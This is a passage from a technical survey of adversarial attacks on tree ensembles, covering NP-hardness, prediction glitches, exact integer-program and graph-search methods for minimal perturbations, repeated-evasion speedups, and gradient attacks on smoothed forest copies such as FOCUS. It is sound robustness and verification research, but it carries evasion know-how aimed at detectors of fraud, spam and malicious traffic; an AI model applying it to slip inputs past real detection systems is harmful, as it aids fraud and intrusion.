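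### Why hardness does not protect trained forests

The NP-completeness proof above shows that some ensembles are hard to attack, unless P equals NP. Those ensembles encode logic puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect a forest trained to detect fraud to resemble them. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles produced by ordinary training may be "practically easy to evade".

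In the 3-SAT construction used to prove NP-completeness, the hard part is finding any input of the other class. This is usually trivial for a trained forest. An attacker on a fraud detector can start from any legitimate payment that the forest classifies correctly. That payment may be very different from the fraudulent one, but the attacker can move it closer while keeping the forest's classification, and stop once the difference is small enough to be useful. NP-completeness does not rule out finding a good but imperfect answer quickly on the models people train in practice.

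Zhang and colleagues attacked a boosted model for handwritten digits with 200 trees per class. They needed about a quarter of a second per image to find adversarial perturbations that averaged roughly twice the minimum size. An integer program found the exact minimum in about six minutes per image. Kantchelian and colleagues used an integer program on a random forest of 80 trees trained to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, and found that tiny changes were enough to fool it.

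Some trained models take exact solvers too long to solve, but that doesn't make them robust. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a boosted model against L0 changes, and their solver was still running on it after a day. Even so, they found smaller perturbations for this model than for the original under L1, L2 and L∞. The hardness is also a problem for defenders, who must rule out every box in range to prove an input safe.

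NP-completeness alone does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that 3-SAT does, was refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but P versus NP remains open. The refutation gives attackers no practical help because, according to Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

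### Glitches

The same box structure can make a model's output jump and then jump back as a single feature increases. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. It consists of three inputs, $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$, that are identical except in feature $i$, where their values increase in that order. The output must either fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. The smaller of the two jumps must also be large relative to the distance between the outer points:

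$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\ |f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{|x_i^+ - x_i^-|} \ge \alpha$$

The largest $\alpha$ for which this holds is the glitch's magnitude.

One of their examples comes from a boosted model that predicts whether a breast mass is malignant. They held all other features fixed and raised the average number of concave points on the cell boundaries from .0507 to .0526 and then to .0539. The predicted likelihood of malignancy went from .80 to .29 and back up to .71. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

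A model can have adversarial examples without glitches. In the three-tree forest, raising either feature can only add votes for class 1, so the output never reverses direction, but the point (3, 5) is only 1 away from class 1 in L∞ distance. The forest would have a glitch if tree A voted 1 only for $x_1$ from 4 to 4.5. With $x_2$ at 6, it would then predict class 1 at $x_1 = 4.4$, class 0 at 4.6 and class 1 again at 4.8.

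A glitch needs at least two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of the middle point. A single tree that tests a feature twice can have a glitch. Chandra and colleagues state that the thresholds must belong to different trees, but their proof doesn't establish this.

They also proved that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if no tree is deeper than four levels. Their proof again starts from 3-SAT, but each clause becomes two trees, and a new feature $r$ controls which is active. At low values of $r$ the first tree of each pair checks its clause, at high values the second does, and in between both return zero. If some assignment makes all $m$ clauses true, raising $r$ takes the output from $m$ to 0 and back to $m$. Otherwise the output at low and high values of $r$ is at most $m-1$, so no glitch exceeds the given magnitude.

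The search tool Vikriti found glitches in all 15 boosted models listed in the results, which had from 4 to 1,000 trees. The minimum magnitude in these searches was low, at 0.001 with features scaled from 0 to 1, but the predicted class also had to flip and then flip back. The tests included no random forests, so the results don't show how common glitches are when trees are trained independently and then vote.

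Glitches were much rarer than ordinary adversarial examples. Chandra and colleagues searched near 2,200 test points from the ijcnn1 benchmark dataset and found 258 cases in which a change of at most .004 altered the prediction, but only 34 glitches. In 35 of the 258 cases, nearby training examples already had different labels, so a changed prediction was to be expected. In 137 cases the nearby training examples all had the same label, and in the remaining 86 there were too few to tell.

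The ijcnn1 model had been trained to resist adversarial examples, but such training did not reliably remove glitches. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the largest glitch magnitude from .07 to .018 on a breast-cancer dataset and from .112 to .022 on a diabetes dataset. On ijcnn1 the largest magnitude fell only from .12 to .11, and on a web-spam dataset it stayed at about .115.

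## Computing the smallest perturbation exactly

A general-purpose solver can find the nearest adversarial example for many trained forests, even though finding an adversarial example is NP-complete in general. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. When the solver finishes, it returns the minimal perturbation $r^*$, whereas an ordinary attack gives only an upper bound on its size.

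### The integer program

The program describes the perturbed input $x'$ only by its answers to the forest's threshold tests. This loses nothing, because all the points in a box give the same answers and the nearest point of a box is easy to find afterwards. There are two main kinds of variable:

- For each test $x'_k < \tau$, a variable $p$ equals 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Identical tests in different trees share one variable.
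- For each leaf, a variable $l$ equals 1 if $x'$ reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.

The first constraints keep the answers about a single feature consistent. A value below a low threshold is also below every higher one, so for a feature with thresholds $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K$ the program requires

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_K$$

The next constraints tie the leaves to the tests. The leaf variables of each tree must add up to 1, so that $x'$ reaches exactly one leaf. Every internal node also gets a pair of inequalities:

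$$\sum_{\text{leaves on the true side}} l \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{leaves on the false side}} l$$

If $x'$ reaches a leaf on the true side, the left inequality forces $p$ to 1, and if it reaches a leaf on the false side, the right inequality forces $p$ to 0. If the path bypasses the node, both sums are zero and the node puts no restriction on $p$. Every path passes through the root, so both inequalities become equalities there.

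One more constraint makes the model wrong. Suppose the original input has a negative score, and let $v_i$ be the value stored in leaf $i$. The perturbed input must then satisfy

$$\sum_i v_i\, l_i \ge 0$$

In a random forest, the leaf values can be votes of −1 and +1, or class probabilities shifted so that zero means a tie.

What remains is the distance. The thresholds of a feature cut its range into intervals, and the cheapest way to enter an interval is to move to its nearer end, so each interval has a fixed cost. The $p$ variables identify the interval, which makes the total cost a linear function of them:

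$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_i w_i\, p_i + C$$

Each weight $w_i$ is the difference between the amounts that the intervals on either side of a threshold add to the objective. For L2 the program minimizes the squared distance, which is a sum over features and is smallest at the same point as the distance itself. The L∞ distance isn't a sum over features, so the program adds a variable $b$, requires it to be at least as large as the change in every feature, and minimizes $b$.

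The program grows linearly with the size of the forest. Its leaf variables don't have to be declared as integers, because the constraints force them to 0 or 1 once every $p$ is 0 or 1, so only the tests need binary variables. Rules about the data are also easy to add. For example, if several yes/no columns encode a single category, such as bank card type, one linear equation ensures that exactly one of them is "yes".

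### One tree in full

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate the program with a single tree that uses two features, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The root tests whether $x_0 < 2$. If so, a second node tests whether $x_0 < 1$ and leads to a leaf worth −2 if true and +1 if false. If the root test fails, a third node tests whether $x_1 < 1$ and leads to a leaf worth −1 if true and +2 if false. The variables $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ represent the three tests in that order, and $l_1$ to $l_4$ the four leaves.

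The input is $(0, 3)$. It passes the first two tests, reaches the leaf worth −2 and gets a negative score. The program for the fewest feature changes that make the score positive is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize} \quad & 1 - p_1 + p_2 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & p_1 \le p_0 \\
& l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1 \\
& l_1 + l_2 = p_0 = 1 - (l_3 + l_4) \\
& l_1 \le p_1 \le 1 - l_2 \\
& l_3 \le p_2 \le 1 - l_4 \\
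& -2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

with $p_0, p_1, p_2$ equal to 0 or 1 and every $l$ between 0 and 1. In the objective, $1 - p_1$ counts a change to $x_0$, since the tree notices one only when $x_0$ reaches 1, and $p_2$ counts a change to $x_1$, which has to fall below 1 to matter.

For squared L2, only the objective changes, to $4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2$. Moving $x_0$ from 0 to 1 costs 1, and moving it to 2 costs 4. The weights of $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the two steps in that cost, 1 and then 3 more. The three tests allow six consistent sets of answers:

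| New input | $p_0, p_1, p_2$ | Score | Features changed (L0) | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0 < 1$, $x_1 \ge 1$ (no change) | 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_0 < 1$, $x_1 < 1$ | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| $1 \le x_0 < 2$, $x_1 \ge 1$ | 1, 0, 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| $1 \le x_0 < 2$, $x_1 < 1$ | 1, 0, 1 | +1 | 2 | 5 |
| $x_0 \ge 2$, $x_1 \ge 1$ | 0, 0, 0 | +2 | 1 | 4 |
| $x_0 \ge 2$, $x_1 < 1$ | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 |

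Under L2, the smallest perturbation raises $x_0$ to 1, a distance of 1. Under L0, raising $x_0$ to 2 is just as good, because only the number of changed features counts.

The program fails without the ordering constraint $p_1 \le p_0$, because the solver could set $p_1 = 1$ and $p_0 = 0$, which describes a value of $x_0$ that is both below 1 and at least 2. That impossible input would reach the leaf worth +2 with a computed L0 distance of zero.

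### How the solver avoids listing every box

For a real forest, a table like the six-row one would be far too long to write out. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking most of the rows. They first drop the requirement that the $p$ variables be whole numbers, which leaves a much easier problem called the linear relaxation. Its minimum can't be higher than the original problem's, since every solution to the original problem is still allowed.

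In the one-tree example, the relaxation has a minimum L0 cost of 2/7. It sets $p_0 = p_1 = 5/7$ and gives the first leaf a weight of 3/7 and the second and fourth leaves 2/7 each, for a total score of exactly zero. A real input reaches only one leaf, so the solver splits the problem on $p_1$. If $p_1 = 1$, the constraints lead to the leaf worth −2, and there is no solution. If $p_1 = 0$, the cost is at least 1, and raising $x_0$ to 1 achieves it. This proves that the minimum is 1.

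The relaxation also greatly underestimates the smallest perturbation on larger models. Chen and colleagues measured this on boosted trees that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The exact minimum averaged .057 in L∞, while the relaxation alone gave .016 in about half the running time. The solver therefore has to close most of the gap by branching, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. The exact program took an average of 23 seconds per image on the digits, but 68 minutes per input on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset.

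### Trees against other classifiers on handwritten digits

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to compare tree ensembles with other kinds of classifier. The task was again to tell 2s from 6s in MNIST images of 784 pixels each. They trained the models on 11,876 images and tested them on 1,990 others. From the test images they chose 100 that every model classified correctly, and for each one they looked for the smallest perturbation under L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

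| Model | Test error | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Boosted trees, 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Two linear models (L1 and L2 penalties on the weights) | 1.5% each | exact |
| Linear ensemble, 30 linear classifiers per class, highest score wins | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network, three small hidden layers | 0.25% | best attack |
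| Kernel SVM, which scores an input by its similarity to training examples | 0.25% | best attack |

The random forest and the boosted trees were the easiest to evade under all four norms, and under L1 and L2 the changes needed to evade them were negligible. The kernel SVM appeared to be the hardest to evade. The neural network and the linear ensemble were about equally hard to evade.

The SVM's first place is the least certain part of this ranking because it rests on an upper bound, not an exact minimum. For the trees and the linear models, the solver proved that no smaller perturbation existed. It could not handle the neural network or the SVM, so the researchers attacked those with projected gradient descent or, for L0, a search that changed one pixel at a time. The perturbations such attacks find can be far larger than the minimum. On the boosted trees of Chen and colleagues for the same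 two digits, a hard-label attack found perturbations averaging .152, against the exact .057. A gradient attack on a smooth model should come closer to the minimum than a hard-label attack on trees, but nobody measured how much closer in the 2016 comparison.

The linear ensemble is a fairer comparison because it made as few errors as the random forest, about four on the 1,990 test images, and the solver computed its perturbations exactly. The forest was still easier to evade, and neither a weak attack on the linear ensemble nor a difference in accuracy can explain this. The two plain linear models were also harder to evade than the forest, although they made more than seven times as many errors.

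The result covers only one pair of digits, 100 images and one forest, and the researchers chose each model's settings to minimize its error on the test images, without regard to robustness. Still, it is evidence against the idea that only nearly linear models have nearby adversarial examples, because a forest is a step function and this one was less robust than every linear model in the study.

The two linear models offer a hint about the cause. The one with an L1 penalty, which concentrates its weight on a few pixels, was much easier to evade than the one with an L2 penalty, which spreads its weight out. When a model relies heavily on a few features, small changes to those features have large effects.

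### Faster bounds from overlapping leaves

Because the solver can take minutes or hours, later methods use the structure of the trees directly. Chen and colleagues fix an L∞ budget, discard every leaf whose box can't be reached within it, and compute the tree-by-tree bound from the remaining leaves.

That bound can combine leaves that no single input reaches together, so the method tightens it by merging trees. It lists all pairs of leaves from two trees, keeps only the pairs whose boxes overlap, and treats each remaining pair as a leaf of one larger tree. In the earlier example of a 205-dollar payment, this removes the impossible combination of "at most 200" and "above 210". Merging the larger trees tightens the bound further, and merging all the trees into one gives the exact answer. In a graph that connects overlapping leaves, the remaining combinations are cliques, sets of leaves that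 are all connected to each other.

A few merges are often enough to give a useful lower bound on the smallest perturbation. On HIGGS, computing the bound took 1.3 seconds per input, while computing the exact minimum took 68 minutes. The bound averaged .0022 and the exact minimum .0028. On a boosted model for all ten MNIST digits, both averaged .011. However, a partly merged graph yields no adversarial example, only a distance within which none exists.

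Veritas, the algorithm in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, searches the same graph but can return examples too. It builds a leaf tuple one tree at a time and keeps a list of unfinished tuples. Each unfinished tuple $s$ gets an optimistic estimate of the score it could reach:

$$f(s) = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{trees decided}} v}_{\text{values so far}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{trees left}} \max v}_{\text{best leaf that still overlaps}}$$

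Veritas always extends the tuple with the highest estimate. The estimate is never too low, so when a complete tuple has the highest estimate, no other tuple can score higher.

In the three-tree forest from the previous section, the input is (3, 5), class 1 needs two votes, and the L∞ budget is 2. If tree A votes 1, then $x_1 \ge 4$ and trees B and C can still vote 1, so the estimate is 3. If tree A votes 0, then $x_1 < 4$ and tree C can't vote 1, so the estimate is 1. Veritas follows the first option, adds the class 1 leaf from tree B and then the one from tree C, and finishes with three votes without having to extend the second option.

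The nearest point with three votes is (4.8, 6), at a distance of 1.8, but (4, 6) wins with two votes at a distance of 1. Veritas did not return (4, 6) because it maximizes the score within the budget rather than minimizing the distance. To find the smallest perturbation, it has to run repeatedly with different budgets to narrow down the smallest one that works.

Two changes make the search useful when time is short. At any moment, the highest estimate on the list is an upper bound on the score, so the search can stop early and still prove an input safe if that bound is low enough. Giving less weight to the remaining trees makes the search complete a tuple sooner, and any complete tuple corresponds to a real input. On a boosted model for MNIST, *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* reports 1,260 searches for the nearest image that the model would assign to a chosen wrong digit. Veritas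 proved the distance optimal to the nearest gray level in 99% of them. It reached the clique method's bounds faster than that method did in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

### Attacking one forest thousands of times

All of these methods start from scratch on each input. But an attacker may need many adversarial examples for a single model, for instance to get hundreds of fraudulent web domains past the same filter, and a researcher always needs many to measure a success rate. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial examples for different inputs tend to change the same features. They used the integer program to compute 10,000 adversarial examples on each of two datasets, MNIST and web spam. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples, and many features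 never changed.

They hypothesize that some parts of an ensemble are unusually sensitive, so crossing a few thresholds there changes the score a lot. This fits what happened to the linear model with concentrated weights.

To find the recurring features, the method attacks 100 inputs and counts how often each feature changes. The 5% of features that change most often form the first candidate set. The method then attacks another 100 inputs and counts the misses, which are inputs where a full search finds an adversarial example but a search restricted to the set does not. If a statistical test shows with 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 25%, the method keeps the set. Otherwise it enlarges the set to 10%, then 20%, then 30% of the features, testing each on a new batch, and uses 40% if every test fails. On average, the final set contained 17% of the features.

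The restricted search is faster because fixing a feature makes the trees smaller. In the toy tree for card payments, the second node tests the age of the account. If the attacker leaves the age at 12 days, the result of that test is known, and only the test of the amount remains. Cascioli and colleagues call this restricted search the pruned search. Any adversarial example it finds also fools the full forest, because the pruned and full forests give the same output whenever the fixed features keep their values. If it finds none, there may still be an adversarial example that changes one of the fixed features.

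The mixed search deals with that problem by trying the pruned forest first, with a strict time limit, and running the full search only if the first attempt fails. It therefore finds an adversarial example whenever the full search would.

The experiments used both the integer program and Veritas as the underlying attack, on ten datasets with 33 to 784 features and with 10,000 inputs per model. The models included random forests, boosted trees and GROOT forests, which are random forests trained to resist perturbations. The table gives averages over all datasets and both attacks, with the extremes in brackets.

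| Model | Pruned search: speedup (largest) | Mixed search: speedup (largest) | Pruned search: success rate relative to full search (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 9.4× (33.5×) | 3.5× (6.4×) | 90% (67%) |
| Boosted trees | 4.7× (15.6×) | 2.7× (5.9×) | 91% (80%) |
| GROOT forest | 11.4× (36.2×) | 4.9× (20.5×) | 89% (75%) |

Across the three kinds of model, the average speedup was 9× for the pruned search and 4× for the mixed search. Pruning sped up attacks on random forests about twice as much as attacks on boosted trees, mainly because random forests took longer to attack without it. For the integer program, Cascioli and colleagues had to limit the forests to 25 trees, and the full search still ran past six hours on two of the ten datasets.

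The pruned search lost about a tenth of the successes on every kind of model. Part of the loss came from the time limit, not the choice of features. The worst case for random forests was Veritas on a dataset of vehicle measurements, where about 16% of the pruned searches timed out and another 17% wrongly reported that no adversarial example existed.

The mixed search is guaranteed to find an adversarial example within a given budget if one exists, but not necessarily the smallest perturbation. It stops as soon as the pruned forest yields an adversarial example, even if a closer one exists that changes other features. For random forests on MNIST, the exact minimum averaged .006 in L∞, while the mixed search gave .023, nearly four times as much. On a forest-cover dataset, the two figures were .102 and .117. The mixed search is as accurate as the full program for measuring success rates at a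 fixed budget, but measuring minimal perturbations requires the full program.

One result shows again how averaging only over successful attacks can mislead. For GROOT forests on a road-safety dataset, the pruned search appears to find smaller perturbations than the exact program (.075 against .092), which is impossible on the same inputs. The pruned search probably failed on about a fifth of the inputs that the full search could attack, so its average leaves out these harder inputs.

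The exact figures also add to the evidence from 2s and 6s. The MNIST task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the average perturbation of .006 is about one and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. Boosted trees had the same average, but GROOT forests averaged .277, so the small distance results from ordinary training rather than from forests in general. Given a budget of .3, Veritas, which looks for a confident misclassification, returned perturbations averaging .289 on random forests of 50 trees. Using that average as a measure of robustness would overstate robustness by a factor of nearly 50, setting aside the different number of trees.

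The method brought no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features or with only categorical features. The tests used only the L∞ norm.

### Exact results from 2025 and 2026

Gerlach and colleagues ran the same integer program with SCIP, an open-source solver, on random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. Running time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the number of trees and the depth. Using a tenth as many trees made the program run between ten and more than a thousand times faster. Because the budget an attacker needs depends more on depth than on the number of trees, they suggest estimating that budget on a forest with fewer trees of similar depth.

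Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget can take much less work than finding the nearest one, because the solver can stop at the first example it finds within the budget.

Research on explanations also studies this problem. A counterfactual explanation tells someone how their data would have to change for a model to decide differently, for example how much more income a rejected loan applicant would need. For a tree ensemble, finding the smallest such change is the minimal-perturbation problem with a chosen target class and extra rules about which changes are realistic. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compare several kinds of exact solver on it. They cite earlier tests in which heuristic methods proposed changes more than ten times larger than necessary.

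Their own method uses constraint programming, in which each variable takes a value from a finite list and the solver repeatedly removes values that can no longer work. Each numerical feature becomes a single variable that holds the number of its interval. In the one-tree example, $x_0$ would have three possible values, with squared costs of 0, 1 and 4 read from a table. The variables $p_0$ and $p_1$ and the constraint that orders them would not be needed.

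Across ten datasets and three types of ensemble, constraint programming performed best overall, but Khouna and colleagues found that a MaxSAT solver worked particularly well on moderately sized random forests in which each tree casts a whole vote. A MaxSAT solver assigns true or false to each variable so that all mandatory clauses hold and the total weight of the optional clauses that fail is as small as possible. It suits these forests because counting votes is easier to express in true-or-false clauses than the arithmetic needed to average probabilities. The integer program remained competitive on ensembles that average probabilities, if they had a moderate number of thresholds per feature and the work of building the model could be spread over many inputs.

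The L0 distance can also be computed using logic. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts a forest into logical circuits and derives the "necessary reasons" for a decision. Each necessary reason is a minimal list of conditions that the input meets, and if all of them become false, the decision can flip. For the input (3, 5) in the three-tree forest, one necessary reason is "$x_1 < 4.8$" and another is "$x_1 < 4$ or $x_2 < 6$". The shortest involves one feature, so the L0 distance is 1. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) counts the sensitive regions of an ensemble rather than finding only the nearest adversarial example. Its tool, XCount, gives approximate counts, with negligible error on most of the cases that an exact counter could finish.

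Zaro recently applied the integer program to two detectors of malicious network traffic, a random forest of 100 trees and a boosted model of 300, and found almost no adversarial examples. The solver could change only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker controls, and its changes had to follow rules such as keeping each minimum below the corresponding average. At a budget of 0.2, the forest still detected at least 99.8% of malicious traffic, and the boosted model's detection rate rounded to 100%. In about 20,000 searches across both models and two budgets, the solver found 55 adversarial examples and left 49 cases undecided.

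Simpler attacks on the same models had also mostly failed, but they changed one feature at a time and could have missed combinations of changes that work. The exact search rules that out for nearly all the traffic tested. It doesn't explain why these models were robust when tiny changes were enough to alter the MNIST forests' predictions. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' thresholds may be on features the attacker cannot change, such as the server's responses, but does not test this. Running the same program with all 82 features free to change would test it directly.

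## Gradient attacks on a smoothed copy of the forest

Unlike integer programs and graph searches, this attack uses a gradient, which the forest itself does not provide. The attacker builds a copy of the forest with a smooth curve in place of every hard split, follows the copy's gradient as FGSM or BIM would follow a network's, and tries the perturbed input on the real forest. The copy uses the forest's own thresholds and leaf values, so it needs no training, but the attacker must have white-box access.

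### Replacing each split with a sigmoid

A test such as $x_1 \ge 4$ jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold. The sigmoid function $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises gradually from 0 to 1 and passes one half at $z = 0$. For a test of feature $i$ against the threshold $t$, the smoothed version is

$$q(x) = s\!\left(\frac{x_i - t}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how wide the rise is. In the integer program, $\tau$ is a threshold instead. The value $q$ works like the probability that the input passes the test, and $1-q$ like the probability that it fails.

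In the real tree, an input follows one path to one leaf. In the copy, it follows every path at once, and each leaf gets a weight equal to the product of the probabilities along its path. With $v_\ell$ for the value of leaf $\ell$, the smoothed tree's output is

$$\tilde T(x) = \sum_{\ell} v_\ell \prod_{k \,\in\, \text{path to } \ell} q_k(x)$$

where $1-q_k$ takes the place of $q_k$ wherever the path follows the failing side of a test. The weights in each tree add up to 1.

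In the three-tree forest used earlier, the input (3, 5) gets no votes for class 1 and would need two to be assigned to that class. With $\tau = 1$, the smoothed votes of trees A and B are both $s(-1) = .269$. Tree C has two tests on its path, so its vote is the product $s(-1.8) \times s(2) = .142 \times .881 = .125$. The average vote is .221, compared with 0 in the real forest.

The slope of a sigmoid split is $q(1-q)/\tau$. Raising $x_1$ increases tree A's vote at a rate of .197 and tree C's at a rate of .107. Raising $x_2$ increases tree B's vote at a rate of .197 and tree C's at only .015, since the input already passes tree C's test on that feature. Dividing by the three trees gives

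$$\nabla \tilde f(3, 5) \approx (.101,\ .071)$$

Both gradient components are positive, so an FGSM step of size 1 raises both features by 1 and lands on (4, 6). Trees A and B now vote for class 1, and the attack succeeds. This is also the smallest change that succeeds under L2 and L∞. Neither feature change alone flips the real forest's vote, but each one slightly raises the copy's score.

### Choosing the temperature

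A sigmoid is steepest at its threshold. Far from the threshold, its slope shrinks by a factor of about $e$ for each additional $\tau$ of distance. With $\tau = 0.1$, the input (3, 5) is $10\tau$ away from the thresholds of trees A and B, so both components of the gradient fall to about .00015.

This matters more for some attacks than for others. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still reaches (4, 6) in one step. An attack that adds the gradient itself to the input needs 13 steps with $\tau = 1$ and about 660 with $\tau = 0.1$. With $\tau = 0.001$, the slope is of the order of $e^{-1000}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, so neither attack changes the input.

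At a high temperature, by contrast, the copy no longer behaves like the forest. With $\tau = 1$, the copy gives (4, 6) an average vote of only .43 and still predicts class 0 there. An attack that kept moving both features equally until the copy changed its prediction would stop near (4.28, 6.28), 28% further than necessary. The copy also gives (3.9, 9) an average vote of .57 and predicts class 1, but only tree B in the real forest votes for class 1 there, so an attacker would be submitting an input that doesn't work.

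Narrow boxes also disappear from the copy at high temperatures. Suppose a model adds up three one-split trees on a single feature, and the total is 1 from 2 up to 2.2 and from 4 upwards, and 0 elsewhere. For an input at 3, the smallest change that flips the output to 1 is a decrease of just over 0.8, into the narrow strip. With $\tau = 1$, the two edges of the strip nearly cancel, the slope is +0.18, and the attack moves up towards 4 instead. With $\tau = 0.1$, the slope is −0.0024, which points towards the strip. As the temperature falls, the nearest threshold dominates the gradient because the slopes from the others shrink faster. The gradient therefore often points in the best direction only at temperatures where it is hard to use.

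Research on training trees by gradient descent faces the same trade-off and has produced two partial remedies. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) replaces the sigmoid with a softsign function, whose slope shrinks with the square of the distance from the threshold instead of exponentially. At a distance of ten times the temperature, it is about 90 times as steep as the sigmoid. *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?* (Mao and Cao, 2024) optimizes a very smooth tree, then repeatedly uses the solution as the starting point for a slightly sharper one. An attacker could do the same, finding a rough direction at a high temperature and correcting it at lower ones. FOCUS and the Smoothed Tree Attack, the two best-documented smoothing methods for finding perturbations, instead use a sigmoid with a single temperature, which the researchers choose by trial.

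### FOCUS

Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, deal with the copy's errors by leaving the decision about success to the real forest. Write $f$ for the real forest's prediction, $y$ for the class it gives the original input $x$, and $\tilde f_y$ for the probability that the copy assigns to that class. FOCUS looks for a new input $x'$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{1}\big[f(x') = y\big]\cdot \tilde f_y(x') \;+\; \beta\, d(x, x')$$

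The bracket is 1 while the real forest still predicts the original class and 0 once the prediction changes, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the distance $d$. Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, the objective combines a term for failing to change the prediction with a term for the size of the perturbation.

While the real forest's prediction is unchanged, the copy's gradient pushes $x'$ away from the original class. Once the prediction changes, the first part of the loss drops to zero and the distance term pulls $x'$ back towards $x$. In the three-tree forest, the push would stop at (4, 6), although the copy still predicts class 0 there. Lucic and Haned ran this search for 1,000 steps per input. The average distance rose until the prediction had changed for every input, and then fell.

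FOCUS produces counterfactual explanations. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) calls these formally equivalent to adversarial attacks. Their purposes differ, because an attacker wants to hide the change and an explanation has to show it. An adversarial example must also make the model wrong, while a counterfactual only has to change the prediction. For example, if the forest wrongly rejected a loan applicant, the counterfactual may correct the error.

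The FOCUS tests cover all test inputs, including those that the forest misclassifies. An input counts as "solved" if FOCUS finds a changed prediction at any distance, which is much easier than finding one within a small $\varepsilon$.

### FOCUS against Feature Tweaking and DACE

The main baseline is Feature Tweaking, a 2017 method that works on one tree at a time. For each leaf that predicts the other class, it moves the input just past the thresholds on the path to that leaf. It then keeps the closest candidate that changes the ensemble's prediction. In the three-tree forest, the candidates would be (4, 5) for tree A, (3, 6) for tree B and (4.8, 5) for tree C, plus a small margin. The first two fail because only one tree votes for the other class. The third succeeds because tree A also votes for that class. However, Feature Tweaking never tests (4, 6), which is closer to the input in L2.

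Lucic and Haned used four datasets with 6 to 23 numerical features, scaled from 0 to 1. On each dataset they trained a single decision tree, a random forest and a boosted ensemble. The models predicted white wine quality, loan default (HELOC), reoffending (COMPAS) or online purchases. They measured distance in three ways, which makes 36 comparisons. The average distance was significantly smaller for FOCUS in 20 comparisons and for Feature Tweaking in 8, with no significant difference in the other 8.

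The overall count overstates how well FOCUS works as an attack, because 11 of its 20 wins came with cosine distance, which measures the angle between two rows of data and isn't a norm attackers usually work under. Across L1 and L2, FOCUS won nine comparisons, lost seven and tied eight. The table gives the results for the random forests, which had 500 trees each.

| Dataset | L2, Feature Tweaking | L2, FOCUS | Inputs where FOCUS was closer (L2) | L1, Feature Tweaking | L1, FOCUS |
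|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | .174 | .188 | 21% | .223 | .312 |
| HELOC | .210 | .186 | 58% | .278 | .284 |
| COMPAS | .075 | .079 | 23% | .078 | .085 |
| Shopping | .028 | .025 | 36% | .030 | .026 |

On the shopping data, FOCUS has the smaller average L2 distance, even though Feature Tweaking did at least as well on nearly two thirds of the inputs. Feature Tweaking must have needed much larger changes than FOCUS on some of the remaining inputs.

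FOCUS solved every input in all 36 comparisons, partly because Lucic and Haned chose its parameters to solve every input and, subject to that, keep the average distance small. Feature Tweaking missed some inputs on two of the boosted ensembles but none on the random forests. A third method, which added random noise 1,000 times and kept the closest successful result, was far worse than FOCUS everywhere, with an average L2 distance of 1.158 on the wine forest.

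The other baseline, DACE, uses a mixed-integer program to find counterfactuals that are close and realistic. Its objective adds a penalty for outliers to the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. DACE found counterfactuals for between 10% and 45% of the inputs, depending on the model, while FOCUS found them for all inputs. On the inputs where DACE succeeded, FOCUS's counterfactuals had significantly smaller Mahalanobis distances for five of six models. On the single tree for wine, for example, the average distance was .542 for FOCUS and 1.325 for DACE.

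This comparison is of little use for judging attacks on forests. DACE allows somewhat larger distances to make its examples more realistic, but the test scored only distance. More importantly, the free version of the solver could handle only six of the twelve models, and none of those six was a random forest.

FOCUS provides good evidence that a rough copy can be enough. Lucic and Haned checked how often each copy agreed with its original on the test inputs, and for the random forests, agreement ranged from 95% down to 70%. The worst copy, for COMPAS under L1, disagreed with its forest on three in ten inputs, but FOCUS still succeeded on every input because it used the real forest's predictions to decide when to stop.

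### How close smoothing comes to the minimum

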